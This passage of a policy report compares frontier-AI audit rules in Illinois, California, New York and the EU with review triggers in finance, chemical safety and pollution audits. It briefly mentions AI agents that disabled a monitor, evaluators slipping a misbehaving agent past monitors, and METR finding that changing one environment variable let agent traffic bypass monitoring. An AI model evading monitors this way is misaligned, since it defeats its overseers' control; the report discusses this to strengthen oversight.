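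The legislature wrote part of the standard itself. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. These duties are all in Section 10, so the auditor has to check them too. If a company announces that it has tested a safeguard and the auditor finds no such test, the auditor can report this even if the company's framework is loosely worded.

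None of this clearly requires the auditor to test a model. A developer must describe its approach to using outside testers and disclose how much it used them, but it could apparently comply by disclosing that it used none. The required report is mostly about the company. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Brundage and colleagues found little outside review of this sort, so the Illinois audits should add something that the usual model tests don't, though they can't replace those tests. The mandatory audit also doesn't check compliance with the act's rules on incident reporting and whistleblowers, because those rules are in other sections.

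### Access, publication and penalties in Illinois

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. "Materials" clearly includes documents, and probably test results and activity logs. It is less clear whether the term includes the model itself or interviews with employees. The developer can require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying, but only to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities at OpenAI under similar restrictions, so an auditor can still do useful work under them.

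If the developer and the auditor disagree about what is reasonably necessary, the act has no procedure for settling it. The Attorney General could argue in court that a developer that withheld evidence failed to have the required audit performed. That would take time, and the auditor would have to be willing to complain about its own client.

The auditor gives its report to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. These grounds are narrower than those in Transluce's agreement with OpenAI. The next year's auditor can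 see the redacted material and report any redactions that broke the rules.

The officials who enforce the act have no clear right to see the whole report. They can ask the developer for access, but the developer may redact what it shows them. Yet the act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public-records requests, which suggests that its drafters expected some to reach the state.

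A bad report doesn't by itself oblige the developer to change anything, because the auditor can only recommend improvements. However, the Illinois General Assembly made large developers liable for a civil penalty if they break their own framework or fail to have the audit performed. Only the Attorney General can sue over these violations, and a critical report could become evidence in the lawsuit. Latham & Watkins put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first penalty can't exceed 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to need an audit, so bad publicity will probably worry developers more.

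Under the Illinois act, the state agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent. A developer then counts as complying with the act to the extent that it follows the designated federal rules. Among other conditions, those rules must require outside audits that are substantially equivalent to the act's or stricter.

### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

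California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but it doesn't require an outside audit. On September 9, 2026, the governor signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, both about auditors. The final text of SB 813, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, specifies that the law doesn't require a company to undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in the state.

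SB 813 creates an official status for expert reviewers, called independent verification organizations. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how reviewers apply for this status, what criteria it will use, and when it may withdraw the status. The criteria must include the reviewers' technical staff, their methods, and their independence from the companies they assess. Those companies may pay them at reasonable market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

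The designated organizations will report to the agency and the legislature each year on their own methods, funding and governance, but they don't have to report what they found at any particular developer.

An earlier version of the bill gave developers a much stronger reason to seek a review. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that it would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption and planned a state commission instead. In the version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed, the commission would have written both minimum standards and more demanding ones. The signed law omits the commission too. It makes an audit performed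 to a recognized standard relevant, but not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm, which may still persuade some companies to get an audit.

AB 1405 covers more auditors and sets lighter initial requirements for them. From January 1, 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must join a public register, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An outside check on whether a developer has followed its framework would probably count, because California law requires developers to follow their frameworks, but a voluntary study of whether a model deceives its users probably wouldn't. Auditors register by supplying information about their business, credentials and methods, and the state expressly does not endorse them.

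AB 1405's independence rules are much more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor must refuse the work if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. This could exclude a consultancy that has large unrelated contracts with the company, although the audit fee doesn't count against the auditor. Auditors may not review systems or controls that they materially helped to design or run, so a firm in Goodfire's position could not help debug a training run and then conduct a covered audit of it. They also may not assign anyone to the audit who worked for the company on the same subject in the previous 12 months.

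Legislators weakened one of these rules. An earlier draft barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after finishing the audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. Licensed accountants and their firms can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the new law, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy for investigation.

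An auditor must tell the audited company about any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. But the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The company and auditor also negotiate whether and when a review happens, what it covers and what the auditor may see, unless another law settles those terms.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names an organization called Fathom as the bill's source. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment group, supported both bills in June, before they took their final form, and called them complementary. Supporters can reasonably regard them as preparation for mandatory audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step toward future audit requirements, and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Until such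 a requirement takes effect, the state will be regulating a service that frontier developers don't have to buy.

### New York: a requirement removed, and a bill to restore it

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, would have required a third party to review each developer's safety plan. Legislators removed that requirement after concerns about its cost and effectiveness, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. They then rewrote the act to bring it closer to California's, and the governor signed the new version in March 2026. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Large developers will have to publish frameworks and report incidents, but the rewritten act has no section on audits (New York State Senate,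 *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had also sponsored the rewritten act, introduced S10373 (New York State Senate, 2026), which would add a requirement that large developers hire a "third party verifier" every year. Developers could not make the fee depend on the findings. These terms closely resemble Illinois's, but several of the bill's other details are better.

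The verifier would have to identify where the framework needs more clarity or detail before anyone can properly judge compliance. This partly addresses the problem of vague promises. A company that promised only to consider appropriate mitigations could still pass, but a published summary might include the verifier's finding that the promise was too vague to check. The verifier would also examine whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its statements to the public and to officials were inconsistent with the verifier's findings.

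New York would gradually take over some of the decisions that Illinois leaves to the developer. At first, a developer could choose any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. By July 2028, a state office would have to adopt rules for accrediting verifiers based on their expertise and their ability to handle conflicts of interest. From January 2029, developers could choose only accredited verifiers. The office could bar a verifier's employees from joining a frontier developer for a period after they leave. It would also specify how much access developers must provide, rather than leave verifiers and developers to work out what "reasonably necessary" means.

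State officials could inspect the full, unredacted report on request. The verifier itself would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing, and the developer would have to link to it. The summary could not contain anything that endangered trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Illinois makes more text public, because developers there must publish a redacted copy of the whole report. But in Illinois the developer also writes the summary, which is all that many people will read, and it has a strong incentive to present the findings favorably.

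S10373 would set the same maximum penalties as in Illinois, $1 million and then $3 million, for any failure to comply with its verification section, which includes the duty to provide access. If a developer refused access, a New York prosecutor could therefore rely on the text of the law, while an Illinois prosecutor would have to argue that refusing access amounts to not having an audit.

Gounardes introduced another bill on the same day, S10456, that addresses the problem of developers writing their own standards. It would have an office within the state's financial regulator set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). Under the two bills together, the verifier would audit a company against a framework whose minimum content the state had set. An audit would then provide some evidence of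 whether the company was safe enough, as well as whether it had followed its framework.

Neither bill looks close to passing. FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) shows no action on the verification bill since the Senate referred it to committee on May 15. The New York State Assembly (2026) received a matching bill, A11636, on July 29 and also sent it to committee. All three bills are from the legislature's 2025–2026 session, so if they don't pass before it ends, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in 2027.

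### The European Union: a voluntary code and a compulsory power

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes a model does so if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models, including by red-teaming them, but they can use their own staff. The EU already requires large online platforms to undergo yearly outside audits under its Digital Services Act, but it didn't copy that requirement for frontier models.

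Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the European Commission accepted it in 2025 as an adequate way to comply with the EU AI Act. Under Appendix 3.5 of the code's Safety and Security chapter, companies that sign commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must know the relevant area of risk, have experience testing models, and keep information secure. The company selects them and must give them adequate access, information, time and resources.

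There are two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators for a particular risk if it can show that the new model is at least as safe on that risk as a suitable earlier model. This makes sense for minor updates, although the company itself makes the comparison. The other exception applies when the company has searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, a company could search in good faith and still find none, but it could also fail by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

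The Code requires each signatory to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, including any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality. The signatory must also explain why it chose its outside evaluators or, if it used none, which of the two exceptions applied and why. This reporting doesn't guarantee that the public will see the results.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while other companies must show compliance by other adequate means. A developer can therefore lawfully release a model in Europe without any outside evaluation if it can satisfy the Commission in another way.

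Article 92 of the act applies whether or not a company has signed anything. It allows the AI Office to conduct its own evaluation of a model when the information it has obtained from the company is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

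Under Article 93, the Commission can also act on what it learns by requiring a company to reduce a serious risk, restricting the model's availability or having the company withdraw it from the market. The developer controls very little, since officials decide when to begin, who does the evaluation, what it covers and what follows. But Article 92 allows these evaluations without requiring them at any set time, so a developer could go for years without one if the AI Office lacks the staff or the will to use its power. The Commission's power to fine these companies began only in August 2026.

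### Testing by governments

Government testing of models in the United States and Britain has mostly been voluntary, and neither country's testing institute can stop a release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The American and British institutes have public funding and assign their own staff, so a developer can't choose a friendlier tester or threaten to stop paying. They may also be able to use classified knowledge, which helps in judging whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is dangerously accurate.

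An executive order such as the one of June 2, 2026 on AI can direct federal agencies, but it can't easily make this testing compulsory. The president generally needs authority from a statute to impose a new duty on a private company.

Under the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency, which specializes in intercepting communications and protecting government systems, would have 30 days for a review and could extend it by another 30. The fixed limit would protect developers against indefinite delay, but it would also restrict how deep the review could go. Even 60 days would suit a focused test of a model's hacking ability better than a thorough examination of the whole company.

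Bills that have not become law expire when a Congress ends. The members elected in November 2026 take their seats on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any expired bills. This applies to both the American AI Security Act and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill on frontier AI.

The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Measure | Status | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
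| **Law in force** | | |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Commission may evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force | Framework required, but no outside audit |
| **Voluntary code in use** | | |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Applies to companies that sign | Outside evaluation of models, with two exceptions |
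| **Law not yet applicable** | | |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit requirement starts January 2028 | Yearly compliance audit; developer hires the auditor |
| California SB 813 | Signed; state criteria due by January 2028 | Official status for expert reviewers; no duty to use them |
| California AB 1405 | Signed; registration compulsory from January 2029 | Register and independence rules for auditors; no duty to hire one |
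| New York RAISE Act | Enforcement starts January 2027 | Framework required, but no outside audit |
| **Bills** | | |
| New York S10373 and A11636 | In committee at last recorded action | Yearly verification; state-accredited verifiers only from 2029 |
| New York S10456 | In committee at last recorded action | No review of its own; state minimum standards for frameworks |
| American AI Security Act | Expires in January 2027 unless enacted | National Security Agency review within 30 days, extendable by 30 |

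## What sets off a review in other sectors?

Illinois will require an audit every year, even if nothing has changed at the developer. The European Commission can evaluate a model without waiting for a set date, but only if officials decide to. Regulators in other sectors used both approaches long before AI, and they also use three other triggers: a company crossing a threshold or seeking approval, an accident or similar event, and the settlement of a legal case. The trigger determines which problems a reviewer can find in time and how easily a company can avoid review.

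### Five kinds of trigger

Listed companies must undergo an audit every year, whether or not anyone suspects them of wrongdoing, so an audit implies no accusation. But a fixed schedule misses what happens between audits, and it lets a company tidy up beforehand or put off a risky change until afterward. Inspectors of food and drug factories deal with this by arriving unannounced. Charnock and colleagues consider unannounced visits for AI developers too, but point out that a developer may need time to vet the visitors, set up devices for them and arrange interviews.

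A threshold or approval trigger sets off a review when a company reaches a certain size or seeks permission to do something, such as sell a high-risk medical device. The review can then happen before anyone gets hurt. But this kind of trigger misses any danger that the threshold doesn't measure, and a company can sometimes avoid it by staying just below the threshold or describing a new product as a minor variation on an old one.

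Accidents, thefts and failed controls can also set off reviews. Reviewing after these events directs scarce reviewers to places where something has clearly gone wrong, but it comes too late to help the first victims. Near misses set off a review only if the rule covers them. If only the company knows about an event, it can avoid a review by keeping quiet, though it risks a penalty if the event is discovered later.

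A regulator with discretion can order a review in response to a tip-off, an odd pattern in a company's reports, or a danger that lawmakers didn't foresee. The company usually has no lawful way to refuse. But the regulator has to know enough to be worried and be willing to act, so a company can avoid a review by not attracting attention.

Finally, a company accused of breaking the law may accept an outside reviewer as part of a settlement. By then the authorities know a good deal about what went wrong, so they can define the review's scope precisely. But this happens only to companies that the authorities have caught, often years after the conduct. A company can avoid the reviewer by fighting the case, or by persuading prosecutors that it has already fixed the problem.

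### Section 166: when a British regulator is worried

Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order an outside review of a firm it regulates. The act calls the reviewer a "skilled person", which usually means an accountancy, consulting or law firm. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, the regulator uses this power when it is concerned about a firm's activities or needs further analysis. The FCA always sets the scope, and the firm under review pays.

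The FCA decides whether a review happens and what it covers, but it usually lets the firm propose a reviewer for approval and sign the contract. It can also hire the reviewer directly. It ordered 31 reviews in 2025/26, and the firm appointed the reviewer in 26 of them. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* lists 8 more between April and June 2026, all with reviewers that the firms appointed.

The 19 of these reviews that finished in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million in total, an average of £2.5 million each, but costs varied widely. According to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026), one review of an insurance intermediary cost £257,940, and two reviews of insurers cost £366,844 between them. The other 16 therefore averaged about £2.9 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

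For a regulator that oversees tens of thousands of firms, 31 reviews is very few. The number also varies a lot. *FCA publishes skilled persons data for Q2 2025* (Wiles, 2025) reports that the FCA ordered 6 reviews between July and September 2025, compared with 14 in the same months of 2024. The FCA says it has several supervisory tools and picks the most effective and proportionate one each time. That may be right, but a firm's customers can't tell whether a drop in reviews means that firms behaved better or that the regulator scrutinised them less.

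Only 3 of the 31 reviews concerned the high-impact firms that have their own FCA supervision team. This is probably mostly because such firms are a small minority, but a regulator also needs outside reviewers less when its own staff already know a firm well. A government that built an expert team to watch the handful of frontier developers might also order few outside reviews.

### The EPA's audits after chemical accidents

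The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a Risk Management Program for sites that hold large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals. Since 1996 the EPA has required many of these sites to audit their own compliance every three years. It has twice adopted a rule requiring an outside audit after an accident, but no site has yet had to comply with either rule.

The first version, issued in January 2017 at the end of the Obama administration, required an outside audit after a single reportable accident. The Trump administration repealed it in December 2019. According to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, companies had until 2021 or 2022 to comply with the main provisions, so the repeal came before those provisions applied.

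In 2022, under President Biden, the EPA proposed to bring the audits back, mostly for sites with two accidents in five years. The final rule of 2024 again required an audit after a single accident. The agency argued that a community shouldn't have to suffer a second accident before an objective party examined the site. It gave companies until May 10, 2027 to comply.

The EPA announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering the 2024 rule. In February 2026, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed two alternatives. One would scrap the audit requirement. The other would keep it for sites with two accidents in five years, but end it after ten years unless the agency decided the results justified continuing.

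Either option would also remove officials' power under the 2024 rule to order an outside audit when conditions at a site might lead to an accident. The EPA says it still agrees with the idea, but that nobody had defined which conditions would count. Without that power, only accidents that have already happened could trigger an outside audit.

Spencer Fane expected a final rule by the end of 2026 (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The Office of Management and Budget still lists the rule at the proposal stage. The 2024 requirement remains in effect until the EPA completes the rulemaking.

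Requiring a second accident before a review would shrink the program a lot. Between 2014 and 2023, 580 facilities had exactly one reportable accident and 177 had more than one. Even if all the repeat accidents had fallen within five years, a two-accident rule would have reached fewer than a quarter of the facilities that a one-accident rule would have.

Of 801 facilities that had an accident between 2004 and 2013, 35% had another within ten years. That seems a high enough risk to justify an audit after the first accident when the next could kill someone. The case for waiting for a second accident is that the other 65% didn't have one in that time, and the EPA says it can't predict which facilities will. The EPA also worries that good auditors are scarce, and that a bad audit could distract a site's staff from its real safety problems.

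The agency admits that it has no figures showing that outside audits improve compliance more than self-audits do, partly because its own reversals kept the audit rule from applying and producing data. It does say that outside audits under enforcement settlements have had clear benefits. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* notes that the agency also cites a fall in reportable accidents, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, as a sign that the older rules were working. The decline doesn't show how many of the remaining 81 accidents an outside auditor might have prevented.

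Cost doesn't explain much of the reversal. The EPA expects its whole proposal to save companies roughly $235 million to $240 million a year, and the audits account for at most $7.5 million of that. If an agency creates a trigger for AI evaluations by regulation, the next administration can likewise remove it before anyone learns whether it works, though it would find a statute like the one in Illinois harder to undo.

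### Threat-led tests under the EU's financial rules

Article 26 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires important financial firms to carry out a "threat-led penetration test" at least every three years. The regulator can ask for a longer or shorter interval. The testers first study who might attack the firm and how. They then imitate those attackers against the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks, while most of its security staff don't know the attack is a test.

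The regulator decides which firms must carry out the test, based mainly on their importance to the financial system and their exposure to technology risk. Each firm then works out which of its critical functions the test should cover, and the regulator has to approve that scope, so a bank would struggle to leave out a payment system it thought was weak.

The firm chooses the testers, who must meet the standards of skill and reputation in Article 27. It may use its own staff if the regulator agrees, but must use outsiders for every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use outsiders.

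DORA's three-year interval would be far too long for a frontier developer, which might train several generations of models in that time. But its secrecy is worth copying. Everyone can prepare for an ordinary scheduled review, while under DORA only a small team inside the firm knows a test is coming. At an AI developer, evaluators could try to slip a misbehaving agent past the company's monitors without warning the staff who respond to alerts.

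### Corporate monitors in US criminal settlements

When the US Department of Justice settles a criminal case with a company, it sometimes requires the company to accept and pay for a monitor. The monitor is an outsider who checks, usually over a few years, whether the company is doing what it promised to prevent another offense. Monitors are fairly rare. According to Compliance Week, Charles Duross oversaw 17 of them in four years as chief of the department's foreign bribery unit.

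*Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025), by the then head of the department's Criminal Division, sets out current policy. The company proposes three to five candidates and says which it prefers. Prosecutors interview them all and can ask for new names if they aren't satisfied. They then recommend one candidate to a standing committee that includes an ethics official. As with most section 166 reviews, the company proposes candidates and officials can refuse them.

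The memorandum puts much more weight on whether a monitor is worth the expense than the 2023 version it replaced. Prosecutors must consider whether the crime could recur in a way that significantly affects US interests, whether another regulator could oversee the company instead, and how much the company has already improved. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) describes the cost limits and the regular meetings among monitor, company and prosecutors as notable changes.

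Each settlement must cap the monitor's hourly rates. The monitor must also submit a budget for the whole job, then get prosecutors to approve an estimate before each phase. These limits protect the company from an open-ended bill, but a monitor who discovers something unexpected may need the prosecutors' permission, though not the company's, to spend time on it.

Galeotti also tells prosecutors to consider whether a company's voluntary use of outside consultants and auditors makes a monitor unnecessary. So the threat of a mandated review gives companies a reason to arrange a negotiated one. A frontier developer facing a serious lawsuit, as OpenAI is in California, could have the same incentive. A settlement could also require outside reviews, as the Federal Trade Commission's privacy orders have for other technology companies.

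### Matching triggers to a model's life

Each of these triggers would suit some moments in an AI model's life better than others, depending in large part on what outsiders can see.

| Moment | What outsiders can see | Suitable trigger | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Data centers and some chip purchases, but not which model is training | Threshold, based on planned computing power | Train just below the threshold and improve the model later |
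| First internal use | Almost nothing | Approval, or compulsory notice | Call the use a test |
| Public release | The release itself | Approval | Call a new model a minor update |
| Serious incident | Harm to people outside the company | Event, perhaps followed by official discretion or a settlement | Classify the incident as minor |
| Change in safeguards | Some changes to public products, but not internal ones | Calendar, plus notice of major changes | Treat the change as routine engineering |

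At the start of a training run, before there is a finished model to test, a reviewer can check the security arrangements and the plan for monitoring the model during training. A regulator needs the developer to report the run. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires developers to do this within two weeks of a model meeting the act's computing threshold, or of knowing that it will. The notice doesn't set off a review by itself, but the Commission learns from it about a model it might want to evaluate.

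First internal use is harder to identify, because staff may try out partly trained versions long before anyone decides that the model is ready. A law could choose a definite point, such as the first time a model can act on the company's own systems without a person approving each step. The developer would still have to report reaching that point. A review triggered by public release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

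Release is the one moment everybody can see, so a developer can't easily skip a review then without being noticed. But the developer also has the most to lose from delay at that point, so reviewers may get only a few hurried weeks with a product the company has already decided to sell.

Whether outsiders learn of an incident depends largely on who suffers it. Hugging Face could detect a break-in on its own systems and report it. If the same agents had disabled a monitor inside OpenAI and done nothing else, only OpenAI or an employee willing to go public could have reported it.

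Changes in safeguards are probably the hardest to catch, because very small ones can matter. According to Charnock and colleagues, when METR tested Anthropic's monitoring, it found that changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read when they run, relabeled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitors. It would not be sensible to require developers to notify a regulator of every such edit. An evaluator who works full-time at the company, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants, has a better chance of noticing these changes.

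Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment for this reason, with regular reviews and event triggers as a stopgap. Brundage and colleagues would divide the work by how fast things change. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture periodically, review major releases and incidents as they happened, and use automated monitoring for what changes daily. They would also state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them stopped being true. For example, if an auditor had approved a model on the assumption that it couldn't reach the internet, giving it internet access would void the approval.

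Event-triggered reviews mostly depend on the developer reporting incidents honestly. Regular audits can help enforce this, because the auditor can compare the company's internal incident log with the notices it sent. A developer that failed to report an incident would then risk exposure at the next audit. With event triggers alone, a developer that reports nothing may never face a reviewer who could discover the omission.

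### When the developer picks the moment

Many reviews of frontier AI so far have had no binding trigger. One advantage is that the developer and evaluator commit to only one review at a time, so they can try something new and see whether it works, as METR and Anthropic did with their three-week exercise.

A developer deciding whether to invite a reviewer usually knows more about its models than the reviewer does. Suppose it trains four models in a year, gets worrying internal results on one, and asks outsiders to review the other three. All three reports could be accurate, and readers would still think too well of the company. This can happen without bad faith, because a team struggling to fix a serious problem has little time to host reviewers and may sincerely intend to invite them later.

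A developer has much less reason to invite reviewers when a problem is serious and nobody outside has heard of it. OpenAI did invite reviewers to investigate the Hugging Face incident even though the news was bad, but the break-in was already public, and a credible outside account could help restore trust.

Charnock and colleagues don't try to measure this selection effect, which would be difficult because there is normally no public record when a developer turns down a review. Developers could help by publishing the proposals they decline, much as Transluce will publish its requests for access at OpenAI and the answers it gets.

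Agreeing on triggers in advance would help more, but the agreement also has to specify who decides whether one has occurred. If the trigger is only "a major increase in capability", the developer and the evaluator may disagree about whether a new model qualifies. If the developer has the final say, it still largely controls when the review happens.

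## Does it change the findings if the reviewed company chooses and pays the reviewer?

A developer that decides when a review happens usually also picks the reviewer, and sometimes pays them. Critics of this client-pays model suspect that it makes reviewers lenient. This is hard to test, because a company that gets a good report from its own auditor may deserve it. A good test needs a second, trustworthy measurement of the same thing, and similar companies whose reviewers work under different terms. Researchers had both in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors measured pollution from factories.

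### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original scheme, the plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper: auditors needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

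Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Industry lost a case in the state's High Court to abolish the audits, in which it argued that the regulator didn't follow them up.

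Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, randomly put 233 of them into a new scheme for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new scheme made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
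- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small margin.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

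Toward the end, the colleges back-checked some plants under the old scheme without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, those auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false reading probably attracts less attention than an implausibly low one. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. Under the new scheme, the gap was about 5 points.

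Plants in the new scheme also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of this, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for plants far above the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

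The researchers also roughly doubled state inspections at some plants, from two a year to four, as described in a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Inspectors cited more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers think this was because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

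### Which of the four changes did the work?

The main results don't show how much each of the first three changes contributed, because they were introduced together and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The changes probably also depended on each other. Plants could have kept looking for lenient auditors if they still chose them, even with a central pool paying. Auditors who were paid more but never checked could have gone on inventing figures.

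There are two hints that checking auditors' work mattered. Auditors in the new scheme abruptly reported about 0.26 standard deviations more pollution when the accuracy bonus began, but they all became eligible for it at the same time, so this comparison isn't experimental. A more tentative analysis suggests that auditors at plants under the old scheme became more accurate after a recent back-check at one of their clients. The results therefore don't show that paying through a neutral fund would be enough to make a developer's reviewer honest.

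The audit firms could evidently measure pollution properly when they had a reason to. In the experiment's second year, 15 of them worked under both schemes at once. Within the same firm, readings at plants in the new scheme were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than readings at plants in the old one.

In 2015 Gujarat made random assignment permanent. Software now assigns the auditors and plants pay a fixed fee, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, a research network that includes the experimenters. So plants are paying again, but they can't choose the auditor or negotiate the fee. J-PAL gives no figures on whether audits under the permanent scheme are as accurate as those in the experiment, and the experimenters warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. India's national audit rules of August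 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

### When S&P started charging the other side

A change in the American credit rating business allows another comparison, though without random assignment. Rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. A change in the economy should have affected both agencies' ratings, so it couldn't easily explain a change in the gap between them.

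S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before it began charging bond issuers, then rose until the gap disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which cut the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. Jiang and colleagues' 2012 article also reports that S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds that were expected to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest. If S&P had simply become more optimistic, its other ratings should have risen too.

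*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), a later study, interprets the same change more favorably. After the agencies began charging issuers, their ratings predicted default more accurately and promptly, relative to those of agencies that charged investors. More optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. The proposed explanation is that a contract between an agency and an issuer improves the flow of private information. Both interpretations could be partly right, since a rating can draw on better information and still favor the client.

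A reviewer's owners can also influence its findings. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied a decade in which two investors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P did to companies in which those investors held important stakes. Both agencies were by then charging the companies they rated, so the fee model alone can't explain the difference.

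### Who pays for factory inspections

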